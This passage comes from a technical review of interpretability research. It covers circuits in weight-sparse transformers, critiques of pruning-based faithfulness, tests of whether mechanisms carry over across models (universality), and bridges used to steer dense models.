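### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its first step is in the first MLP, where two neurons respond to the token that opens the string:

| Token | "Quote detector" neuron | "Quote type" neuron |
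|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | Positive | Positive |
| Opening single quote | Positive | Negative |

The second step happens in one attention head, ten layers later. The head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value, so it attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string. Suppose the key gives the opening quote a score of 5 and each of 20 other tokens a score of 0. Softmax then puts 88% of the attention on the quote. If the type is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head outputs 0.88 or −0.88, and the sign determines which quotation mark the model predicts.

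The head's query appears to be the same everywhere. When the researchers fixed it at a constant over the whole training distribution, the model's loss rose by only 0.000026. This is better evidence than a test on the task alone, because it uses the intact model and ordinary text. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges of the two neurons and the head's key and value channels, so the explanation leaves out most of their connections. Some of the nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training text.

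### Counting brackets

The circuit that chooses between one closing bracket and two works in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket marks that token in three channels of the residual stream.
2. A head in layer 2 attends equally to all tokens so far and averages the marks. The result stands for the depth of nesting.
3. A head in layer 4 turns this average into a decision. Its softmax includes a fixed extra term, called an attention sink, which absorbs nearly all the attention when the average is low. When the average is high enough, the head attends to the text instead and raises the score of the double bracket.

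Since the second step takes an average, the circuit doesn't truly count. The table shows what it would predict if the threshold were 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray opening bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets (wrong) |

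The sparse model failed on long lists and made the mistake with the stray bracket. Both errors were predicted from the circuit, and this is the best evidence that one of Gao and colleagues' circuits is faithful.

The published diagram, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is simplified. Layer 3 computes much the same average as layer 2 and adds it to the same channel, so the researchers deleted that part by hand and scaled up layer 2 to compensate. They first checked that the two signals rise and fall together. Replacing layer 3's signal with a multiple of layer 2's (plus a constant) raised the loss by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 for deleting it. The diagram also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 edges between them.

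Their third example is only partly interpretable. The circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token where its value was assigned, and a later head matches that name and copies the type from there. Each circuit took a researcher roughly a day, and Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks because they looked simple.

### Circuits that the full model does not use

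In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the method on two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models were 1,024 to 4,096 channels wide, and the dense model was 128. Drori measured circuit size by counting nodes instead of edges. On two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

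The circuits also looked readable, but Drori then tested whether the full models used them. One test changed a pronoun task into nonsense. In the ordinary task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name is Mia. In the nonsense version, the right continuation is "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. A pruned model with about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these right, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the ordinary task. Although the nonsense task took more nodes, there is no reason to expect a model trained on normal stories to contain a circuit for it at all.

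Pruning can produce behaviour that the full model lacks. Suppose the name "Rita" activates four nodes, which change the score of "when" by +2, +1, −2 and −1, and that each node's average contribution is zero. In the full model these changes cancel, so the name has no effect on "when". If pruning keeps the first two nodes and fixes the others at their averages, the name raises the score by 3. With thousands of nodes, a search can find many such combinations. Drori cites earlier work in which similar masks made even networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks.

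The nonsense test shows that a small circuit with a low loss isn't necessarily faithful. Gao and colleagues' reverse test would have rejected the circuit found in the nonsense test, since the full model can't lose an ability it never had. The problems in Drori's other results are harder to detect with the reverse test, because they involve tasks that the full model does perform.

In one circuit for the ordinary pronoun task, the only attention head attends equally to every token, although the same head attends strongly to the name in the full model. The pruned version has no queries or keys left, but it still works because its value channels respond strongly to names and barely to other tokens. Pruning could remove the key from the quotation example above in the same way. If the head attended equally to all 21 tokens, its output would shrink from 0.88 to about 0.05, but the sign would still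 be right, and rescaling the logits could compensate. Someone reading that circuit would miss that the head attends selectively to the quote in the full model.

Pruning also changed what some nodes represented. One MLP output channel separated questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict which kind of sentence it was. Another channel recorded the gender of the first name in a sentence in the pruned model, but didn't depend on that name in the full model. Interpreting such a node from its activations in the pruned model therefore gives the wrong account of its role in the full model.

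The clearest failure came from a task with two names. The model has to choose a pronoun that refers to the first person, and the pruning data contained only sentences in which the two people had different genders. Two rules fit that data equally well:

| Beginning of sentence | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him | him |
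| when rita was at the house, alex hugged | her | her | her |
| when leo went to the shop, samuel urged | him | her | him |

The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it must mostly use the first rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the genders were the same, so they used only the second rule. Others generalised well. The full model might contain a weak version of the second rule alongside the first, in which case the pruning didn't wholly invent it. That could also explain why the model's accuracy drops from 89% to 81%. Even so, a researcher who pruned only once and got one of the wrong circuits would have misidentified the model's main mechanism.

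*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem, circuit non-uniqueness, in which two different circuits both perform nearly as well as the full model on the task. As with Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks, we then can't tell from good performance which circuit the model uses. Pruning can give different results even from the same random start. In the vision transformers of *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), two identical pruning runs on a GPU differed on 3% of the nodes.

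### How far the criticism reaches

Drori fixed deleted nodes at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages. Drori had switched to zero because it usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post was surprised, having generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. The failures may therefore not be as common in Gao and colleagues' circuits, which also come from deeper models trained on code.

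Gao and colleagues' argument for using averages is still open to the same objection. They accept that fixing many nodes at once can push a model into states that never normally occur, but expect this to harm performance much more often than help it. That is plausible for nodes chosen at random, but pruning isn't random, and the researchers ran it 256 times for each model and task to find the best settings, so it can pick out the rare deletions that help.

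They also acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter standard, causal scrubbing. It requires that performance not drop when researchers swap any two activations they claim mean the same thing, or when they replace an irrelevant node's activation with any value it takes on ordinary text. The sparse models allow the swaps on only some tasks. In early results, the replacement condition alone was much harder to meet than the test that replaces activations with their averages.

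Drori concludes that the pruning is at fault and that these results say little about whether sparse training is a good idea. This seems right, because the nonsense circuit shows what the search can construct from a model, and a search can do the same with a dense model. *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* found that, when tested more precisely, well-known circuits in standard models were also much less faithful than reported, and that the kind of ablation helps determine which circuit counts as correct. The criticism does weaken the comparison between sparse and dense models. If pruning partly builds its circuits, the factor of 16 measures how easily one can cut a small working circuit out of each model, which may differ from the size of the circuit each model uses. A wider model also gives the search more nodes to choose from.

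Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also tested whether circuits in sparse models are necessary. They trained a weight-sparse model the size of GPT-2 small and looked for circuits for four tasks. On two of them, deleting the circuit barely reduced the model's preference for the right answer, or even increased it. But the sparsity constraint was much weaker than in the 2025 models, since only about 68% of the weights were zero and activations could be dense. The researchers also ranked units by an estimate of their effect instead of learning which to keep, and Gao and colleagues had found that such rankings give much larger circuits than learned masks do. The result is a warning that sparse weights don't guarantee a necessary circuit, but it is not a failed replication of the 2025 models.

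### Normalisation and stricter ablations

Pruning can also succeed because of layer normalisation. Suppose that 20 nodes each write 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 2, and that normalisation divides the residual stream by 10, so a signal of 0.2 reaches the unembedding. If pruning keeps only four of the nodes, they write a total of 0.4, but with most of the other activity gone, normalisation might divide by 1. The signal would then be 0.4, twice as strong as before.

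Drori tested this by recording the divisors in the full model and reusing these frozen values in the pruned one. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, as the explanation predicts. On the task with two names, freezing the divisors helped circuits from the larger model handle same-gender sentences but made circuits from the smaller model worse, so freezing is not a complete solution.

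Another commenter on Drori's post proposed deleting random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or letting a second optimisation, the adversary, choose the subset that does the most damage. The usual test deletes all of these nodes at once, which leaves cancellations undetected. If the circuit is faithful, the choice of subset should not matter. In the "Rita" example, the adversary could restore the nodes that contribute −2 and −1. The effect on "when" would drop from 3 back to 0, and the circuit would fail the test.

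*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that an adversary with complete freedom is too strict a test. In some theoretical models of superposition, circuits that are inactive on an input still add a little random noise to the output. The adversary could delete the inactive circuits whose noise is negative and keep those whose noise is positive, so that harmless noise adds up to a large error. The remedy is to make the adversary use the same deletions for many inputs. Noise that is positive on one input will often be negative on another, while a real cancellation, like the one in the example, persists across inputs. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind this work, has trained explanations of a standard 67-million-parameter model to withstand adversarial deletions, so the approach is workable at the scale of today's sparse models.

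Drori suggests pruning weight-sparse models with a more faithful method and then checking whether their circuits are still smaller than those of dense models.

### Explaining one weight at a time

One can also study weight-sparse models without pruning them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked when a single weight matters across all of a model's training text, not just on one task. They set one MLP weight to zero and found the tokens at which the prediction changed most. A language model then read the passages containing those tokens and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what the passages had in common. For example, a function might return "true" when the current token is "import" or "from".

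To score a function *f*, the researchers compare four versions of the model. Let *L₀* be the loss of the intact model and *L*∅ the loss with the weight deleted everywhere. *L*(*f*) is the loss when they restore the weight only where *f* is true, and *L*(not *f*) the loss when they restore it only where *f* is false. Then

recovery = 1 − (*L*(*f*) − *L₀*) / (*L*∅ − *L₀*)

inverse = 1 − (*L*(not *f*) − *L₀*) / (*L*∅ − *L₀*)

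score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose that deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where *f* is true lowers the loss to 2.001, and restoring it only elsewhere lowers the loss to 2.008. Recovery is then 0.9, inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens. A function that is true at random for 30% of tokens would score about 0.3, so with the limit of half, a random function can't be expected to score above 0.5.

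With 100 guesses per weight, some will fit by luck, so the researchers tested the best function on text that the language model had not seen, and then on ten separate samples of such text. The "robust" rate counts only weights whose average score over the ten samples is high and clearly above chance.

| Model | Same text as the guesses | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
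| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense), varied text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the sampled non-zero weights. The first model comes from Gao and colleagues and the two story models from Drori. The fairest comparison is between the story models, because they learned from the same text. The sparse story model's robust rate is about six times as high as the other's. The Python model's higher rate may partly reflect how regular code is.

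The measurement also favors sparse models, because each of their few weights matters more and its effect is easier to distinguish from noise. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models still do better when they compare weights with similar effects, but the dense models have hardly any weights with large effects to compare. The absolute rates vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the functions, but the order of the four models stayed the same with all four language models they tried.

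This method avoids the main problem with pruning because it never searches for parts to delete. It explained some weights in one of Drori's sparse models as well as in Gao and colleagues', which supports Drori's view that sparse training can produce readable parts even where pruning misrepresents how they work together. But around 85–90% of the non-zero weights have no robust explanation, and the explanations that exist describe when a weight matters rather than what it computes.

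One weight in the quote-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. No function of the current token alone could describe when this weight matters (the best scored −0.98), because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When functions could also use the eight preceding tokens, the best scored 0.83. But most functions depend on only one to three neighbouring tokens, and none tracks a condition such as being inside an open string. The method would therefore count a weight as uninterpretable if its role depended on such a condition over a long passage, even if the weight has a simple description.

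## Whether networks built differently learn the same mechanisms

Even a perfectly faithful account of a weight-sparse transformer describes only that transformer. Applying it to a standard transformer requires premise 3, that networks with similar tasks, data and behaviour use similar mechanisms. Interpretability researchers call the general form of this claim the universality hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that if the hypothesis holds only loosely, even a complete understanding of one model may not generalise to others.

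### Four levels of sameness

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of universality, which correspond roughly to the levels below. Networks that agree at one level may not agree at the next.

| Level | What two networks share | How the next level can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Outputs | The two XOR networks agree on every pair of bits, but their neurons respond to different things |
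| Features | Properties of the input that they represent | Two networks can both place numbers on circles and, on Zhong and colleagues' account, add them differently |
| Algorithm | Intermediate steps | The same steps can run in different heads, or in directions that span several neurons |
| Layout | Corresponding heads or neurons | – |

Even networks that differ only in their random starting weights can behave the same way but be laid out differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small recurrent networks that track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Each network's circuit was the smallest set of units for which patching in activations from another input produced that input's answer more than 90% of the time. All 30 networks had perfect accuracy, but ten had two-unit circuits, nineteen had three-unit circuits and one had a four-unit circuit.

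Even a single model may use more than one mechanism for a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. A circuit found on one variant was faithful on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested. A standard transformer may therefore have no single mechanism for verb agreement.

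### Circuits across training and scale

The best evidence for a shared algorithm in language models comes from Pythia, a family of open transformers with many saved training checkpoints. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits for four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Pythia does this in three steps:

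1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Other heads use this information to direct later heads away from "John".
3. The later heads copy "Mary" to the output, while another group lowers the score of the repeated name.

The heads that copy names formed after about 2 to 8 billion training tokens in models of different sizes. Individual heads then changed what they did. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task.

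To check whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step's effect came from the expected type of head. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and didn't shift dramatically during training. They were also high in the larger models. However, the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the others used to detect repeated names. A share of 50% also means the model could be using other routes to the same answer.

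This is good evidence that the algorithm is more stable than the layout, but the models share an architecture, a training set-up and a dataset. Tigges and colleagues think that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may show less agreement. *Position* (2026) says that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, or in GPT-2 small trained from another random seed.

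### Few shared neurons, many shared features

Gurnee and colleagues looked for shared neurons under favourable conditions, in five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and found the neuron in each of the other models that correlated with it most strongly. From these correlations they subtracted a baseline, the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons, and called a neuron universal if the average remainder was above 0.5.

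Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) counted as universal, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Universal neurons were active less often than others and usually had a clear meaning, such as a medical context or a comma just before the current token. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that ablating them significantly increases the model's loss.

This small overlap is much stronger evidence against a shared layout than against shared features. A neuron that responds equally to four independent features has a correlation of only 0.5 with a neuron devoted to one of them, so two models could have all the same features and very few matching neurons. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m. Feature directions from different seeds match only after a suitable rotation, so in this report's terms, changing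 the seed relocates features.

Sparse autoencoders make it possible to compare features across architectures. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention heads, and it mixes neighbouring tokens through a short convolution, a weighted sum over a few adjacent positions. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer of both models, then matched each Pythia feature to the most similar Mamba feature.

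| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba's features | 0.74 |
| Features of Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Features from a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture reduced similarity only slightly more than changing the seed did, and much of the remaining mismatch came from the autoencoders themselves. Comparing individual neurons instead of autoencoder features showed almost no similarity.

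However, the features that matched best were mostly simple ones, such as those active on a single token or punctuation mark. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Any network that keeps its input tokens distinguishable could produce matches for the simple features, and earlier work found that autoencoders produce plausible-looking features even for transformers with random weights. Comparing Pythia with an untrained Mamba would show how much of the 0.74 depends on learning. Pythia and Mamba also had the same training data and tokenizer.

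Wang and colleagues then traced how Mamba copies repeated sequences. Like a transformer with induction heads, it joins each token to the one before it, stores the pair and looks it up later. But Mamba joins the tokens by convolution and writes the pair into its state one position late. They conclude that the two models use the same induction algorithm, though they compared the circuits by inspection, not with a quantitative measure.

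### Do representations converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed a broader claim about shared representations in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as saying that increasingly capable models converge toward a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, data and even modality (such as text or images). If so, premise 3 should become safer at the level of features as models improve.

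The evidence consists of similarity scores. Researchers run two models on the same inputs and check, for instance, whether inputs close together in one model are also close together in the other. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming". But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks get higher scores partly just because they are larger. One reason is that researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the larger models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

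The correction compares each score with the scores obtained after shuffling which inputs are paired across models. It removed most of the convergence in global measures, which compare the overall arrangement of inputs. Models still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were. For example, one model might place "cat", "dog" and "car" at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and another at 0, 1 and 2.5. Each word has the same nearest neighbour in both, but the distance from "dog" to "car" is 9 in one and 1.5 in the other.

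*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes the correction, arguing that applying it to a maximum over layers can remove a real trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues separately that similar representations would not establish that models have converged on a single underlying reality.

Even the strongest version of the hypothesis would only partly answer whether findings from a constrained model carry over to a standard one. The hypothesis concerns which inputs a model treats as similar, and two models can match in this respect while computing their answers differently. Such a match still helps a researcher judge whether a standard model is likely to distinguish the same things as a constrained one.

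### One family of solutions, different members

Small networks allow a stricter test because researchers can try to work out the whole algorithm. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on seven groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. One was S₅, the 120 ways to reorder five objects. This task is a larger version of the S₄ task that Liu and colleagues gave their BIMT network.

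Their proposed algorithm uses a representation, here meaning a way to assign each element *a* a matrix *ρ*(*a*) so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements. The network looks up *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*) and multiplies them to get *ρ*(*ab*). It then scores each candidate answer *c* by

trace(*ρ*(*ab*) · *ρ*(*c*⁻¹))

where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c* and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when *c* = *ab*. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is twice the cosine score that Nanda and colleagues found.

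Every group has a fixed list of basic representations, and a network can use any set of them that identifies the answer. For S₅, one of them is a single number, the reordering's sign, which only narrows the answer to half the group. Others use matrices with four or more rows. Across 50 random seeds, networks most often used the single number and one of the four-row representations, but they varied in which representations they used and how many. Transformers consistently used fewer representations than MLPs. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which they share specific features and circuits.

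*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) later disputed the algorithm itself. It repeated the set-up for S₅ with 128 networks and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except where the matrix is a single number. The paper argues that neurons sort reorderings into classes called cosets. In its example, a neuron adds one number for the first reordering to one for the second, each 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The two numbers cancel when, and only when, the combined reordering puts object 5 first. An active neuron therefore rules out that outcome, and enough neurons of this kind rule out every answer but one.

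Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. In their explanation, the representation matrices permute a small set of vectors, and the network has a neuron for each pair of vectors in the set. They tested this explanation by writing a program that uses it to guarantee a network's minimum accuracy without trying every input. Of 100 networks trained on S₅, 45 got a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy, and roughly half got no useful guarantee. The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any of the 100.

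All 100 networks had the properties that both earlier groups had observed in individual neurons, but the full algorithm is established for only about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not fit the coset account, and the effects were still in the same direction. A researcher who finds the same pattern and the same response to interventions in a constrained and a standard model could therefore still be wrong to conclude that they share an algorithm.

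The new explanation also accounts for some of the variation between seeds. Two of the four-row representations of S₅ look equally complex, but networks learn one much more often. The smallest set for the more common one has 5 vectors, so a circuit needs 25 neurons, whereas the other needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons. If networks tend to learn the members of a family that need fewer neurons or connections, a constraint that changes the penalty on either is likely to change which member they learn.

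How much universality researchers find also depends on how abstractly they describe an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues describe all the known solutions to modular addition with one template, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the network combines these sets. They compare the template to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. It is safer to assume that a standard transformer shares such a template than that it shares a specific circuit, but the template gives less guidance about what to look for.

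### The standard transformer is constrained too

So far, "constrained" has described networks restricted to make them easier to interpret. Standard transformers also have restrictions that shape their mechanisms. Each layer can only add to the residual stream, attention copies information through fixed matrices, and the unembedding applies a linear map to the final state.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that these restrictions explain why features tend to be directions. The argument covers features that occur in more than one context and can be read by a linear part of the model, such as the unembedding. Reading such a feature means taking the dot product of the state *h* with a fixed vector *w*. If two contexts have the same feature value, *w* · *h* must be the same in both, so their states can differ only at right angles to *w*. For example, if *w*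 = (1, 0), the states (2, 5) and (2, −1) both give 2. The information this part reads therefore lies along one direction in every context. Layer normalisation preserves this, since it maps the direction to another fixed direction and changes only the strength from context to context.

The argument is sound but proves less than the paper's title suggests, because its definition of a feature already requires that a linear map can read it. It doesn't show that every feature a transformer uses meets this requirement. An MLP can respond to a non-linear combination of directions, and Saurez and colleagues exclude features that work through queries and keys.

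Their most relevant experiment removes one of the restrictions by replacing the linear unembedding with an MLP. They trained a two-layer transformer of this kind on division modulo 97. It reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same states reached only about 20%, and the embeddings did not form a circle. With some other random seeds, the embeddings did form a circle and the probe succeeded. A non-linear readout therefore allows solutions that a linear one would not.

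They infer that linear readouts force such directional structure, but they rely on earlier research for their evidence about networks with linear readouts. A linear readout requires only that the answer be readable from the final state. Morwani and colleagues constructed a network that stores every pair of inputs separately, and it has a linear readout but no circles. In this report's terms, the linear readout probably selects circles rather than making them inevitable.

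They also tested language models, using the state at a word such as "mammal" as a direction for recognising examples, such as species names. In Llama 3 8B, this identified the right class of animal 84% of the time and the right emotion 52% of the time, with six options each. These scores come from the best attention head on each task, so they overstate the method's typical accuracy. In GPT-2 small, the best head identified the right class of animal only 25% of the time, against 17% for guessing. The results support shared directions in the larger models, but they don't show that the architecture is the cause, since every model tested had the same linear parts.

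Some mechanisms depend on the standard architecture. GPT-2's confidence neurons, for example, stopped working when Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation, so there is no reason to expect them in a network that never had it, even if its task and data are similar. Conversely, Mamba's features resemble Pythia's, perhaps partly because both models have a residual stream.

Mechanisms are therefore most likely to carry over when they depend on what the constrained and standard models share: the task, the data and the common parts of their architecture. In the weight-sparse transformer's bracket-counting circuit, the averaging step needs only ordinary attention, so a standard transformer could easily learn it, and dense models do make the same mistake on long lists as the sparse one. The threshold step relies on the fixed extra term in the softmax, so a standard transformer without that term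 would have to set the threshold another way.

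## Direct tests of carry-over to a standard model

A standard transformer could easily learn the bracket circuit's averaging step, but to find out whether one has, researchers have to compare the sparse model with a particular dense model. The weakest comparison is to check whether both models do poorly on the same text, and the strongest is to edit one model and look for the matching effect in the other.

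### The same tokens are hard

The per-token losses of Gao and colleagues' sparse and dense models correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models with different random seeds. The sparse model is therefore unlikely to have reached its average loss by being good at different things from the dense model, for example by memorising common idioms but tracking variables poorly.

A high correlation between two models' per-token losses is weak evidence that they share mechanisms, because the text itself largely determines which tokens are hard. Most Python programs continue "for i in" with "range", and any competent model will predict it, but no model can reliably guess the name a programmer chooses for a new function. Suppose that 90% of the variance in loss between tokens comes from the text and the other 10% from how each model works. Two models with unrelated mechanisms would then have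 a correlation of 0.9. If half of the model-specific part were shared, the correlation would rise only to 0.95.

A sharper test would average each token's loss over many models, including some that are not transformers, subtract that average, and correlate what remains.

### Failing on the same long lists

Gao and colleagues found that both sparse and dense models fail on long nested lists. This failure is better evidence of carry-over than shared difficulty is, because it is specific and follows from the averaging in the bracket circuit. It is evidence against the dense models counting brackets exactly at every text length.

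But other algorithms have the same weakness. In the bracket-balancing transformers of Friedman and colleagues, the first layer attended broadly to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second used the depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket. A head can compute depth this way by averaging +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing bracket, but that average also shrinks as the text gets longer.

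The table compares this rival with the sparse model's circuit as Gao and colleagues describe it, which uses only opening brackets. Both predict a double bracket when the average is above 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening / closing brackets | Tokens | Average of openings | Average of openings minus closings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested list | 2 / 0 | 10 | 0.20: two (right) | 0.20: two (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 / 0 | 20 | 0.10: one (wrong) | 0.10: one (wrong) |
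| Flat list after a stray opening bracket | 2 / 0 | 12 | 0.17: two (wrong) | 0.17: two (wrong) |
| Flat list after a short, finished list | 2 / 1 | 12 | 0.17: two (wrong) | 0.08: one (right) |

Only the test in the last row distinguishes the two algorithms. One would have to run this test on both models, because finished lists are common in Python and the sparse model may handle them with parts that the simplified circuit leaves out. If the sparse model failed and the dense one didn't, the two models would be using different algorithms even though both fail on the same long lists.

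Another possible explanation is that very long nested lists are rare in the training data, so both models are bad at them. One could test this by keeping the list short and putting a long comment before it. A head that averages over everything would still fail, but a model that was only unfamiliar with long lists should do well.

### Do the same parts matter?

When a constrained model starts from a standard model's weights, researchers can also check whether the same heads matter in both. Draye and colleagues found a 40–50% overlap for GPT-2, but they give a chance level only for their comparison of attention edges, not for heads. The overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how many heads they counted as important. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so two random sets of 10 would overlap by about 7% on average, and two random sets of 60 by about 42%.

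A high overlap shows only that the two models use the same heads, which may do different things in each model. A low overlap is just as ambiguous, because the constraint may have moved the algorithm to other heads without changing it.

### Bridges

Sparse and dense models with separate training have no matching units, so one can't simply copy an edit from one to the other. Gao and colleagues therefore took an existing dense model and trained a new sparse model alongside a set of bridges between the two. There is a bridge before every attention block and every MLP block, and each has two parts:

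- The **encoder** multiplies the dense model's residual stream by a matrix and keeps only the largest values, positive or negative. The result is a prediction of the sparse model's residual stream.
- The **decoder** multiplies the sparse model's residual stream by another matrix to predict the dense model's.

A bridge thus has the form of a sparse autoencoder, except that its features are the channels of a second working model.

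The sparse model still learns to predict text, but its training adds three terms to the usual loss:

1. **Translation error.** This is the squared error of the encoder's and decoder's predictions, relative to the size of what they predict.
2. **Dense to sparse.** The dense model runs up to some block, the encoder translates its state, and the sparse model finishes the computation. The term measures how far the resulting probabilities are from the dense model's own.
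3. **Sparse to dense.** The sparse model runs first, the decoder translates, and the dense model finishes. The term again compares the result with the dense model's own probabilities.

The second and third terms use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the dense model gives a single quotation mark a probability of 0.9 and a double one 0.1, and the mixed run gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

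The mixed runs matter because translation error weights each part of the residual stream by its size. The type of an open quotation mark might be a tiny part of the state, so a bridge could lose it with almost no translation error. But the mixed run would then predict the wrong quotation mark, and the KL terms would penalise that.

A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model runs each block. Training on all of them would take a lot of compute, and Gao and colleagues use only those that switch models once.

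### Steering a dense model through a bridge

To edit the dense model, the researchers pick a node from the sparse model's circuit that matters for a task and seems to encode a particular feature. They measure how its activation differs between the actual prompt and a contrasting one. They multiply this difference by the node's row in the decoder matrix, adjust for the two models' different scales, and add the result to the dense model's state.

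For example, suppose a channel is 2 inside double quotes and −2 inside single quotes, and its row in the decoder is (0.5, −0.25). Switching from double to single quotes changes the channel by −4, so the researchers would add (−2, 1) to the dense model's state. At half strength, they would add (−1, 0.5).

They report two experiments, both on the same four-layer dense model.

| | Quotation marks | Colons |
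|---|---|---|
| Node in the sparse model | A channel for quote type, read by the last attention block | A channel read by the last MLP, strongly negative on lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except" |
| Prompt | A string that opens with a double quote | Code that ends in "return True" |
| Edit | Towards a single quote | Towards "while True" |
| Effect on the dense model | A steep rise in the probability of a single quote | A smaller rise in the probability of a colon |

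Gao and colleagues conclude that they at least partly edited the dense model's own representations. The edits show that these channels have meaning outside the sparse model too. But two hand-picked examples don't show how often such edits succeed, and the researchers call the work preliminary.

The two models may agree because the sparse model was trained to fit this particular dense model, so its circuits are not independent evidence of what transformers tend to learn. Korznikov and colleagues have the same problem in reverse, since they trained a dense layer to copy a sparse one.

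The reply is that a bridge is meant to explain one existing dense model, so it should fit that model closely. The dense model also didn't change to fit the sparse one, so its response to an edit is a fact about the dense model.

However, the response doesn't show that the edit works through the dense model's usual mechanism. The sparse-to-dense term rewards the decoder for any vector that leads the dense model to the right prediction. In the colon experiment, only one MLP and the unembedding follow the edit, so the added vector might raise the colon's logit directly. The dot product of the added vector with the colon's unembedding vector would help check this. The quotation experiment allows a better check because, if the edit changes only the state at the opening quote, the last attention block must read the quote type from there for the edit to affect the prediction at the end of the string.

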